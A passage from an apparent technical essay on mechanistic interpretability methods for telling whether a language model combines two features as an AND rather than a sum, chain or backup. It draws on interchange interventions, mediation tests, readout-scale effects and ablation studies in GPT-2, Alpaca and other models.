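Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show how an average IIA can hide where a candidate fails. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute (P AND Q) OR R, where P, Q and R are comparisons between input tokens, each true half the time. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for where the network represents the final answer. One candidate in layer 7 had an IIA of about 0.78. To find where it failed, they sorted the inputs into two groups, within each of which nearly all swaps gave the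 predicted output. P AND Q was always false in one group and always true in the other.

We would expect this pattern if the candidate carried only R. Copying R gives the right answer whenever the source's R is true, which is half the time. When the source's R is false, the answer is right only if P AND Q has the same value in both texts, which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected accuracy is therefore 81%, close to the observed score.

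The team applied the same procedure to P AND Q and found a nearly perfect match at a later token, and an earlier partial match that separated P from Q. They concluded that the network computes (P AND Q) OR R rather than (P OR R) AND (Q OR R). The two formulas give the same output on every input, so testing the network's outputs alone could not have distinguished them.

High accuracy within a group can be uninformative. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues tested a set of directions meant to represent the language spoken in a city. The IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should not change the language, so directions that had no effect would also score high.

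### Whether the latent carries the joint effect

The swaps of A and B show how the network responds to the parts, but not whether the composite latent is responsible for that response. Determining this requires a mediation test, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that bypasses it. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes how Vig and colleagues used this analysis in 2020 to trace gender bias through a transformer's layers.

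The test adds two runs to the usual four. To check whether the latent is necessary for the joint effect, the researcher switches on both parts at layer 5 but holds the layer-10 latent at its value from the run with neither part, which is usually zero. To check whether the latent is sufficient, the researcher leaves both parts off and sets the latent to its value from the run with both on. The researcher makes both edits by changing the activation along the latent's decoder direction.

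The first five rows below use the earlier conjunctive model, with outcomes 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 2.4 and an extra effect of 2.0 when both parts are present. The last row uses the additive model. In all six rows, the latent's contribution is assumed to simply add to the rest unless noted otherwise.

| What the latent's direction carries | Both parts on, latent held off | Both parts off, latent patched in |
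|---|---|---|
| All of the extra effect | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Half of the extra effect | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| The extra effect, but only if the parts are also present | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The extra effect, with a backup that takes over | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| A merged sum of French and legal | 0.1 | 2.4 |

If the latent carries all of the extra effect, keeping it off leaves 0.4, because French and legal each still contribute a little separately. The two numbers can also differ as measures of the latent's importance. A latent can be necessary but not sufficient if later layers also need the component features, or sufficient but not necessary if the network can produce the effect another way.

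The merged sum seems to give the best result even though the model computes no AND, because the edits switch French and legal themselves off and on. French alone gave a readout of 1.3, and adding legal should not cancel that, so the readout of 0.1 with both parts on and the latent held off is a sign of trouble.

The interaction contrast makes this check systematic. Holding the latent off changes only Y11, because the latent is already off in the other three runs. The contrast falls from 2.0 to 0 for a latent that carries the extra effect, and from 0 to -2.3 for the merged sum. A clearly negative value suggests that the edit has also removed the parts, and the researcher should repeat the test with only the portion of the latent's direction outside the span of A and B.

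### Price brackets in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on a large language model. They used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and told it to say yes if an item's price fell between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. The correct answer is the AND of two comparisons, one with each limit. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

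The team compared four small causal models that all solve the task perfectly but compute different intermediate variables. To look for these variables, the team used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to use for each one. They searched seven layers and many token positions, with three training runs per experiment. The table gives each causal model's best IIA next to the approximate score with random directions.

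| Causal model | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

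The two boundary models fit much better than the other two. They are compatible, since the left-boundary model also checks the upper limit, but in its final step and without a separate variable. Its higher score is therefore not evidence that Alpaca ignores the upper limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that the other boundary model scores lower because aligning two variables at once is harder.

The directions also worked in new settings. The left-boundary directions, trained on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, scored 0.94 on that bracket and 0.95 on an unseen one from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The directions for both boundaries scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the answers were "True" and "False". On prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the IIA was still 0.71, so Alpaca probably uses much the same mechanism when it makes mistakes.

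As a control, the team ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task. Some directions reached an IIA of 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). But these directions' scores fell to zero in all of the new settings. Without the tests in new settings, the search through a large random network could have looked like a modest success.

The study is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each limit, but weaker evidence about how it combines the results. Each swap used one source, and the scores are averages over swaps. None of the rivals was a sum, and a network that adds the two checks and outputs yes above a high cutoff gives the same answers as an AND. One of the four combinations, in which both checks fail, never occurs in the task because no price is both below the lower limit and above the upper one. A swap can create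 that combination, for example by copying the lower-limit check from a price below the bracket into a run with a price above it, but the result is less trustworthy than those of other swaps.

### Can a flexible mapping fit any causal model?

In DAS, the researcher trains the mapping between the small model and the network, so a high IIA may reflect the training instead of the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme case. If the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every causal model that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible output, some activation produces it. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the exact input from its activation and replace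 that activation with one that gives the required answer.

This also happened in experiments on the task of naming who receives an object, using a causal model whose one variable was the order of the names. With a small neural network as the mapping, IIA reached 100% on language models with random weights. With linear mappings, IIA rose during training roughly as the language model learned the task.

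Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears directly on ANDs. They trained one small network to use the formula (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R) and another to use Q AND (P OR R), which always gives the same answer. With linear mappings, the correct formula fitted each network's second layer essentially perfectly, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 on the first network and 0.65 on the second. With flexible mappings, both formulas fitted both networks almost perfectly, so the test could no longer show which formula each network used.

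One reply is to test the mapping on new material. When the team used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the random model, but the flexible mapping still worked perfectly on the trained one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings to allow. Another reply is to avoid training the mapping. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does this by simplifying a network and mapping each remaining activation to itself.

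Restricting the mapping to linear functions helps but isn't enough, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. One of its examples is the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to more than 9, so 1 carries over to the tens. If the network has a "carry" variable, copying its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer to 81. The team found a two-dimensional space in Llama-3.1-8B where such swaps worked, but removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

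The mapping had joined two unrelated directions, one that distinguished sums that carry from sums that do not and one that raised or lowered the answer by ten. Changing the first therefore moved the activation along the second, although the model does not normally connect them. The team could also link the carry direction to changes other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would require. In the mediation test, the space was sufficient to control the answer, but the model apparently did not need it to compute the answer. The small drop in accuracy is not conclusive, because other components may have compensated.

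Testing an SAE latent avoids some of this flexibility, because SAE training sets the decoder directions without using the network's output, so they aren't tuned to pass the test. Choosing the best of thousands of latents is still a search, so the researcher should confirm the result on prompts that weren't used to choose the latent. *Parasite Features* also suggests that an SAE could itself merge two unrelated directions into one latent.

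The earlier comparison pair, French and "in capital letters", is a useful control here too. If the whole procedure, including any search for directions, scores that pair as high as "French and legal", the procedure is flexible enough to find an AND in almost any pair of features.

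## When a plain sum looks like an AND

A model can simply add the effects of French and legal and still produce the four outcomes of an AND. This happens when the readout curves upward as the total grows, so the second contribution moves it further than the first. The most common example is the curve that converts logits into probabilities.

### One sum on three scales

Suppose the model is choosing only between *pourvoi* and *maison*. If z is the logit difference, the probability of *pourvoi* is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let z start at -8, and let each part add 5.

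| Readout | Neither | French only | Legal only | Both | Contrast | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | -8 | -3 | -3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.0003 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.89 |
| Logarithm of the probability | -8.00 | -3.05 | -3.05 | -0.13 | -2.03 | -0.26 |

On the logit scale, the model simply adds the two parts. On the logarithmic scale, the sum looks closer to an OR. On the probability scale, the share is 0.87, as high as for the earlier conjunctive model. This is because a probability near zero hardly responds to the logit, so adding the first part seems to do almost nothing, while adding the second moves the total through the steep middle of the curve.

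The share also depends on where z starts. If z starts at -2, the probabilities are 0.119, 0.953, 0.953 and 0.9997, and the share is -0.89, which is close to an OR. If z starts at -5, the share is 0. The same additive mechanism can therefore look like an AND on some prompts and an OR on others. A researcher who finds this mixture should sort the prompts by Y00. If the share falls steadily as Y00 rises, the curve is the likely cause.

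### Interactions that rescaling can remove

Memory researchers have long had this problem. They measure the probability of recall but want to know about something hidden, such as the quality of the stored information. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) argued that if researchers know only that one rises with the other, they can't conclude anything definite about the hidden quantity from most interactions in the measured probabilities, because a suitable rescaling could remove them.

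Replacing the conjunctive model's outcomes of 0.1 (neither part), 0.2 (legal), 0.3 (French) and 2.4 (both) with 0, 1, 2 and 3 preserves their order but makes the contrast 3 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 0. The contrast can be removed this way whenever each part raises the readout both with and without the other. So even a share of 0.87 on the logit scale could come from a plain sum, if something downstream transforms the sum nonlinearly enough.

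No increasing rescaling can remove a reversal of sign. Suppose the outcomes are 0, -1, -1 and 1 for neither feature, French alone, legal alone and both. Adding French lowers the readout when legal is absent and raises it when legal is present. In a sum, French always changes the readout in the same direction, and an increasing rescaling preserves the direction of every change. Geneticists call the equivalent pattern in mutations sign epistasis. A sum can still produce a reversal if it passes through a curve with a peak. *Sign epistasis caused by hierarchy within signalling cascades* models fitness with such a curve. Evidence of heat, for instance, might first raise the probability of "warm" over "cold" and then lower it in favour of "hot". If one contribution reaches the peak and two overshoot it, the outcomes are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is an XOR.

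This safeguard is of little use here because an AND does not reverse any signs. A perfect AND, with outcomes 0, 0, 0, 1, survives any strictly increasing rescaling because equal outcomes stay equal. But Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call this case "borderline nonremovable", since it depends on an effect being exactly zero. A test so hard that everyone fails it in three of the four conditions gives the same pattern. In a network, an exact zero often comes from a ReLU, which imposes the same kind of floor.

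Researchers often overlook the problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in one year of a psychology journal and classified only four as impossible to remove by rescaling.

### Estimating the curve from many features

Four outcomes are too few to distinguish a curve from an interaction, but many combinations that share one curve can be enough. Geneticists who measure combinations of mutations use this idea. In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) simulated five mutations with purely additive effects, then passed the totals through a gently saturating curve. A standard analysis of the results produced false interactions among as many as four mutations.

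To correct for a curved scale, Sailer and Harms plot each observed value against the value predicted by adding up the average effects of the mutations. A curved scale makes the points follow a curve, and specific interactions scatter them around it. The next step is to fit the curve, transform the data to remove it, and measure the interactions that remain. In a simulation with both a curve and real interactions, this correction raised the R² between the estimated and true values from 0.24 to 0.93. Sailer and Harms also reanalysed seven published datasets. Five had curved scales, but interactions among three or more mutations remained in all seven after the correction.

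An interpretability researcher could do the same with many pairs of features and one readout. If the pair French and "in capital letters" fell on the shared curve while the pair French and legal fell well above it, the curve would not explain the result for French and legal. Interpreting the data takes some judgement, because a curve and a set of specific interactions can often fit the same data. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* discusses which description is more meaningful. *MoCHI*, a tool for analysing mutation data, fits both at once.

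### Which scale to report

The logit difference remains the best default for questions about mechanism, but the probability is more relevant to questions about behaviour, such as how often the model will write *pourvoi*. A superadditive effect on the probability is then a real fact about the model's behaviour, even if the effects on the logits only add.

Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single proper scale exists. Response times may reflect how fast a person accumulates evidence, which may reflect the firing of neurons, and effects that add at one level can interact at another. Likewise, effects that add at one layer of a network can interact at another. Researchers who claim that two parts interact should therefore name the scale and give the four outcomes in both logits and probabilities.

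The log probability is a useful third readout because the direction of its bias is known. It flattens as the logit rises, which makes sums look subadditive. Loftus showed that when a curve flattens in this way, a superadditive readout must come from a superadditive hidden quantity. So if the parts raise the logit of *pourvoi* and leave the logits of other words unchanged, a positive contrast in log probability is evidence against a plain sum of logits.

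### Recalling a fact by adding up evidence

Factual recall is the best-known real case of separate contributions that suffice only together. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how models complete prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, including sports, capital cities and employers, and worked mainly with the model Pythia-2.8b. They used direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each component's output adds to each word's logit, and extended it to split an attention head's contribution by the tokens the head attends to.

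They found four mechanisms. Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, without favoring the right one. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers also promote many countries. "Italy" ranks first because both the subject and the relation promote it. "Albania" came second and "Rome" third, which fits this account.

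Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the "true" logit if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant bias subtracts 1.5. The totals are -1.5 with neither property, -0.5 with only one and 0.5 with both. The contrast is 0 because the logit is a plain sum, but the model's answer is still an AND, since it answers "true" only for multiples of 6.

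The Colosseum example, with invented numbers, also shows how much the comparison word matters. Suppose the subject adds 3 to both "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 3 to both "Italy" and "Spain".

| Readout | Neither | Subject only | Relation only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Italy" minus an unrelated word | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| "Italy" minus "Rome" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
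| "Italy" minus "Spain" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Whether "Italy" alone has the highest logit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing "Italy" with "Rome" hides the subject's contribution, and comparing it with "Spain" hides the relation's. *Pourvoi* minus *maison* likewise cancels whatever French adds equally to both words, so a researcher should also compare *pourvoi* with an English legal term such as "appeal" to see what French contributes.

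The attribution is not strong evidence that the model adds, because components write into a running total, so this method will express any logit as a sum, apart from the final normalisation. Better evidence is that the contributions barely depend on each other. Subject heads promoted "basketball" even when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from, and the relation heads' outputs changed little from one subject to another. However, the relation sometimes affected where subject heads attended, and preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Chughtai and colleagues also did not measure how important each mechanism is.

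Later work has mostly accepted this account. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a refinement of the standard picture of recall. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the year influenced the answer both through the model's representation of the subject and directly at the last token, and these two contributions added together.

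Within the subject's representation, however, the effects of the year and the subject were not purely additive. Niwa and colleagues estimated the typical effect of a year from other subjects, and this estimate recovered at most about a quarter of the effect of the true representation. The rest was specific to the combination of subject and year. A sum at the output can therefore include a contribution that already combines the parts.

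Facts stated in the prompt may be another exception. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gave models lists such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and then asked about one of the facts. After the question, the model's internal state tracked that fact's position in the list rather than the name in the question. If a list states several facts about each person, the person and the relation together determine the position, so the effect of changing both need not equal the sum of the effects of changing each one.

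### Curvature

The amount of interaction that a curve produces follows a simple formula. Suppose part A adds a vector u to the activation x, part B adds a vector v, and Y is the readout as a function of the activation. Then

Y(x + u + v) - Y(x + u) - Y(x + v) + Y(x) = uᵀ H̄ v

H is the Hessian, the table of Y's second derivatives, which records how the slope in each direction changes as the activation moves in another. H̄ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the activations in the four runs. The left side is the effect of A with B present minus its effect with B absent. Adding B changes the slope along u, and the second derivatives measure that change. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the equation for a model component and everything that bypasses it, and the same algebra covers two parts added at one site.

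Suppose the activation is a single number x, and Y = x². The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so edits of size u and v give a contrast of 2uv. The contrast is 2 when both edits are 1, and 0.5 when both are 0.5. For other functions, halving both edits also cuts the contrast to about a quarter, as long as the curvature stays roughly constant.

If the downstream computation is affine (linear apart from a constant), its second derivatives are zero, so the contrast is zero however large the edits are. The contrast is also zero if each part has its own nonlinear effect and the two effects are simply added, as in Y = a² + b². A false AND can therefore arise only when a nonlinear function acts on both parts together.

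Language models contain many such curves, including softmax, normalisation and the smooth activation functions in MLP layers. Some contrast is therefore almost inevitable, and its size matters more than whether it is nonzero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found far less contrast in artificial transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a network's weights. In 99 of 129 programs, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input they tested. A method that performs well on compiled models may therefore never have been tested on a false AND.

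Their results also show the effect of edit size. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 Small by noising and by denoising. The two rankings would agree if there were no interactions. Their correlation was 0.996 when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and 0.513 on a task that compares two years, where the prompts differed more.

Smaller edits produce fewer false ANDs, but the test also detects fewer real ones, because weakly adding the French and legal features may not activate a neuron that does detect French legal text.

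### Thresholds, saturation and normalisation

A ReLU is linear on either side of its kink. If all four runs fall on the same side, the ReLU contributes no contrast. If only the run with both parts crosses the kink, the ReLU turns a plain sum into a perfect AND. An SAE's encoder can do this, and so can any threshold in the model's own later layers.

Thresholds can also hide an AND. Suppose the total is 0 with neither part, 0.5 with either alone and 2 with both, so the pair has a bonus of 1 over the sum of the separate effects. A later unit that responds only to totals above 3 does not respond in any of the four runs.

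Saturation hides real ANDs at the other end of the scale. If the logit difference is 0 with neither part, 3 with either part alone and 10 with both, the contrast is 4. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.953 and almost 1, and their contrast is -0.41. A strong AND looks like an OR because either part alone already brings the probability close to 1. A researcher can avoid this by choosing prompts on which the single-part outcomes are well away from both ends of the scale, or by measuring the response before it saturates.

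Normalisation affects even the logits. Suppose the activation has length 10 before either feature is added, and French and legal each add 5 in new, perpendicular directions. The model rescales the result to length 10 and then sums the components along those two directions. The output is 0 with neither feature, 4.47 with either one alone and 8.16 with both, so the contrast is -0.78 although the model only sums the two features. A real bonus of about 1 for the pair, written in another perpendicular direction that the output reads equally, would be hidden because it would bring the contrast back to zero. The error can have the opposite sign if the features cancel something large in the activation, because the divisor then shrinks. Holding the divisor at the same value in all four runs removes the effect and gives 0, 5, 5 and 10 for the plain sum.

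### A double dose of one part

Suppose the readout is max(0, x - 1), where x is the total contribution and each part adds 1. French or legal alone gives 0, and the two together give 1. To test whether the model requires legal specifically or only a larger total, the researcher can leave legal out and add French at twice the strength.

| Response | A | B | A and B | Double A | Double B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
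| Shared threshold: max(0, a + b - 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND: the smaller of a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a shared threshold, doubling French works as well as adding legal. With an AND, no amount of French is enough.

The control comes from pharmacology, where researchers test whether two drugs reinforce each other. A drug cannot reinforce itself, so a sound method must find no interaction when the "second drug" is another dose of the first. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* calls this the "sham experiment". The interaction contrast fails this test. If a second dose of French replaces legal in the example above, the four outcomes are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which would mean that the model computes "French AND French".

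Dose additivity, also known as Loewe additivity, passes the test by treating one drug as a quantity of the other. Let D_A be the dose of A that produces a given response alone, and D_B the dose of B that does so. If the drugs do not interact, doses d_A and d_B together produce that response whenever

d_A / D_A + d_B / D_B = 1

Half of D_A with half of D_B should thus have the same effect as a full dose of either. A rival standard, Bliss independence, treats the drugs' effects as independent probabilities. *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* simulated pairs of drugs that were additive by Loewe's standard and found that Bliss independence classified them as synergistic when their dose-response curves were steep. Inferring an AND from probabilities that rise steeply with a summed logit is the same mistake. Studies that use the Bliss method often combine each drug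 with itself to decide how large an effect must be to count as an interaction. In a network, the researcher could likewise measure the contrast for many features, each paired with itself, and check whether the contrast for French and legal exceeds that range.

The double dose also helps with the problem of scale. The sum a + b is never more than twice the larger of a and b, so if the readout rises with a + b, A and B together cannot give a higher readout than both double A and double B. A result higher than both therefore rules out every increasing curve applied to a + b, which the four original runs could not do.

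This reasoning assumes that doubling an edit doubles the part's contribution, and we can check this with the part's own readout. If doubling the French edit does not roughly double the preference, in logits, for French words over their English translations, the control has not delivered a double dose. The French and legal directions also should not overlap much, or a double dose of French will include some of the legal feature. Double doses can push activations outside their natural range, so a surprising success deserves the same scrutiny as any other result from unnatural activations.

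A network can also fail the control and still compute something reasonably called an AND. The shared threshold in the table is the same ReLU(a + b - 1) that builds an AND from two on/off inputs. If French never occurs at double strength in real text, this unit fires there only on French legal text. To tell a dedicated unit from a general threshold, the researcher can replace legal with an unrelated feature that also raises *pourvoi*. A unit that reads only French and legal does not respond to the substitute, but a general threshold, such as the one at the model's output, responds to any feature that raises the word.

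### A grid of doses

Passing the control does not prove an AND either. Suppose each part works through its own pathway and each pathway saturates at 1. French and legal together then give 2, while a double dose of either gives only 1. Yet the outcomes for neither part, French alone, legal alone and both are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is a plain sum. *Additive Dose Response Models* points out that Loewe's assumption that one part can stand in for the other suits drugs that act in the same way. It does not suit these two parts, which act through different pathways.

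A grid of doses gives a fuller picture. With five strengths of each part, say 0, ½, 1, 1½ and 2 times the normal one, it takes 25 runs per prompt. Three strengths already show the main difference:

| Strength of legal | Threshold, no French | Threshold, French × 1 | Threshold, French × 2 | AND, no French | AND, French × 1 | AND, French × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
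| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When the latent applies a shared threshold to the sum of the French and legal features, points of equal response lie along diagonals, because a unit increase in one feature offsets a unit decrease in the other. An AND produces L-shaped contours instead, since increasing the French feature has no effect once the legal feature is the weaker of the two.

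The grid can also rule out sums in which each part has a curved effect of its own. Loftus gives a numerical example of the test, called double cancellation, which we can recast as probabilities of *pourvoi*:

| | Weak French | Medium French | Strong French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong legal | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Medium legal | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Weak legal | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Every row and every column rises, so a rescaling could remove the interaction from any four cells taken alone. But no sum fits the whole grid, whatever the output curve and however each part's effect changes with its strength. If one did, strong legal plus medium French would have to exceed medium legal plus strong French, because 0.70 is more than 0.65. Medium legal plus weak French would also have to exceed weak legal plus medium French, because 0.45 is more than 0.35. Adding the two inequalities cancels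 medium legal and medium French, so strong legal plus weak French would have to exceed weak legal plus strong French. The grid has the reverse, with 0.50 for the former and 0.55 for the latter.

Small differences like this one could be noise, so the researcher should check that the violation recurs on new prompts. The absence of a violation does not rule out an AND. Suppose the French and legal parts each saturate at 1, and a later unit responds only to the amount by which their total exceeds 1. The unit computes a function of a sum, so it will never violate double cancellation. But its output stays at zero when either feature is absent, however strong the other becomes, so it is reasonable to call it an AND.

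## Telling an AND from a chain or a backup

Even with a sound measurement scale, a researcher can mistake how two parts are related. If part A matters only because it produces part B, removing either one breaks the behaviour even though nothing combines them. The model may also have a backup for a part, so removing that part changes little even though the model normally relies on it. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from attention heads, which copy information between tokens, rather than from SAE features.

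### Why ablation cannot separate a chain from an AND

In a chain, A causes B and B causes the output. For example, a model might detect legal vocabulary in a French text only after detecting that the text is French. The "French" feature at layer 5 then activates the "legal" feature at layer 8, and later layers make *pourvoi* more likely in response to "legal" alone.

Let a and b be 1 when the features are present and 0 when they are absent. Let r_A be 0 if the researcher ablates A and 1 otherwise, and define r_B in the same way. In the chain, a = r_A, and b copies a unless the researcher ablates it:

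Y = b = r_B × a = r_A × r_B

In an AND, each part arises separately from the text, so a = r_A and b = r_B:

Y = a × b = r_A × r_B

The two formulas are identical, so no combination of ablations can distinguish the models. To distinguish them, the researcher has to remove French at layer 5 while clamping b ("legal" at layer 8) to its value from the intact run, so that the model doesn't recompute it.

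| Run | Chain | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 1 | 1 |
| A ablated, B free to respond | 0 | 0 |
| B ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| A ablated, B clamped on | 1 | 0 |

The output remains in the chain but disappears in the AND. If we use the last row as the outcome for "B only", the chain's four outcomes are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Its contrast is therefore zero, and the pattern matches a readout that follows B alone. Adding "legal" at layer 8 to a text with neither part is the same test, since that run also has B on and A off.

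Many real connections combine elements of ANDs, chains and backups. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish mediation, where A affects the output through B, from amplification or calibration, where A affects the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or cancels A's signal. Patching whole components gives the same results for both. Path patching, which lets a change in A reach only one chosen later component, can tell them apart because only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

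It is also risky to infer a chain from its links. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. The paper treats this non-transitivity as a general limit on methods that compare a run with an altered one. A researcher who suspects a chain should therefore test it from end to end.

### How a backup hides a dependence

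In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found both chains and backups in GPT-2 Small. They studied the naming task mentioned earlier, in which the model must finish "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. One way to find the answer is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The readout is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, and it averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples.

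They traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token | 9 | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| S-Inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
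| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Help to replace the Name Movers after an ablation |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The small drop alone would have suggested that the Name Movers hardly mattered.

A backup can hide an AND in the same way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer increases another's effect, and Heimersheim and Nanda report that this replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. The table applies that figure to the earlier conjunctive model for French legal text, on the assumption that a backup restores 70% of the loss when one part is missing and nothing when both are.

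| Backup | Y00 | Y10 | Y01 | Y11 | Contrast | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.87 |
| For French only | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.74 | 2.4 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| For French and for legal | 0.1 | 1.77 | 1.74 | 2.4 | -1.01 | -0.44 |

A backup for one part makes the AND look mostly additive, and backups for both parts make it look more like an OR. Checking each part's own readout helps detect these backups. If the model still prefers ordinary French words after the ablation, something has restored "French", so the run does not show how the model behaves without it.

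Self-repair is common but incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual attention heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Other components compensated for many of the heads in later layers, but a small, noticeable effect on the logits remained, so a dependence will usually still be detectable.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is a permanent part of the computation, rather than something that starts only after damage. For example, one head in GPT-2 Small suppresses whichever token the model currently predicts. Ablating a head that promotes this token also reduces the suppression, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. Compensation that always cancels 30% of each part's effect shrinks the effects equally in every run, so a sum still has an interaction contrast of zero. But a backup that starts working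 only below some threshold changes the contrast, as in the table.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing the main circuit and then searching for components that have become important. In a feature test, the researcher could ablate "French", search for other directions that affect *pourvoi* more than before, and ablate those too. The researcher could also hold later components at their values from the intact run, so that no backup can respond. But this also freezes any later unit that computes the AND, so the researcher should freeze only suspected backups.

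### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues' gate-sorting method searches a whole network for such structures. They define a gate as one receiving component and the components that send it input. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if every sender is present. In an OR gate, one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, which may have only one sender, each sender makes its own contribution. As described earlier, a connection belongs to an AND if only the noising search finds it, to an OR if only the denoising search finds it, and to an ADDER if both do.

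These searches change individual connections rather than whole components, which helps avoid mistaking a chain for an AND. Suppose two senders feed the same receiver, and the second sender also takes input from the first. Corrupting the first sender's connection to the receiver leaves the second sender unchanged, whereas ablating the first sender would change both of the receiver's inputs. In a chain with no other requirements, both searches find every link, so each link counts as an ADDER with one sender.

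To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed either one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver, on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They measured the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities move from the original ones. If a gate's total effect is 1 and it has two equal senders, the predictions are:

| Gate | One connection removed | Two removed |
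|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | ½ | 1 |

The results broadly supported the labels. For ANDs, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one. For ORs, removing one had little effect, and for ADDERs, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. However, this doesn't show that the ADDERs really add, because for small changes KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Removing two equal contributions can therefore have four times the effect of removing one.

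Chen and colleagues saw the problem of mismatched thresholds, described earlier, in practice when they fixed the noising circuit at 100 connections and varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. When the denoising circuit was much smaller, it missed many ADDER connections, which were then labelled as ANDs, and when it was much larger, ADDER connections were labelled as ORs. They therefore recommend circuits of about equal size.

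This remedy can distort the counts. If the two circuits have exactly the same number of connections, the number found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. The method will then report as many AND connections as OR connections, whatever the network computes. The proportions also varied with the search algorithm. One found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while another found mostly ADDERs. The counts are therefore weak evidence about how common ANDs are in GPT-2 Small.

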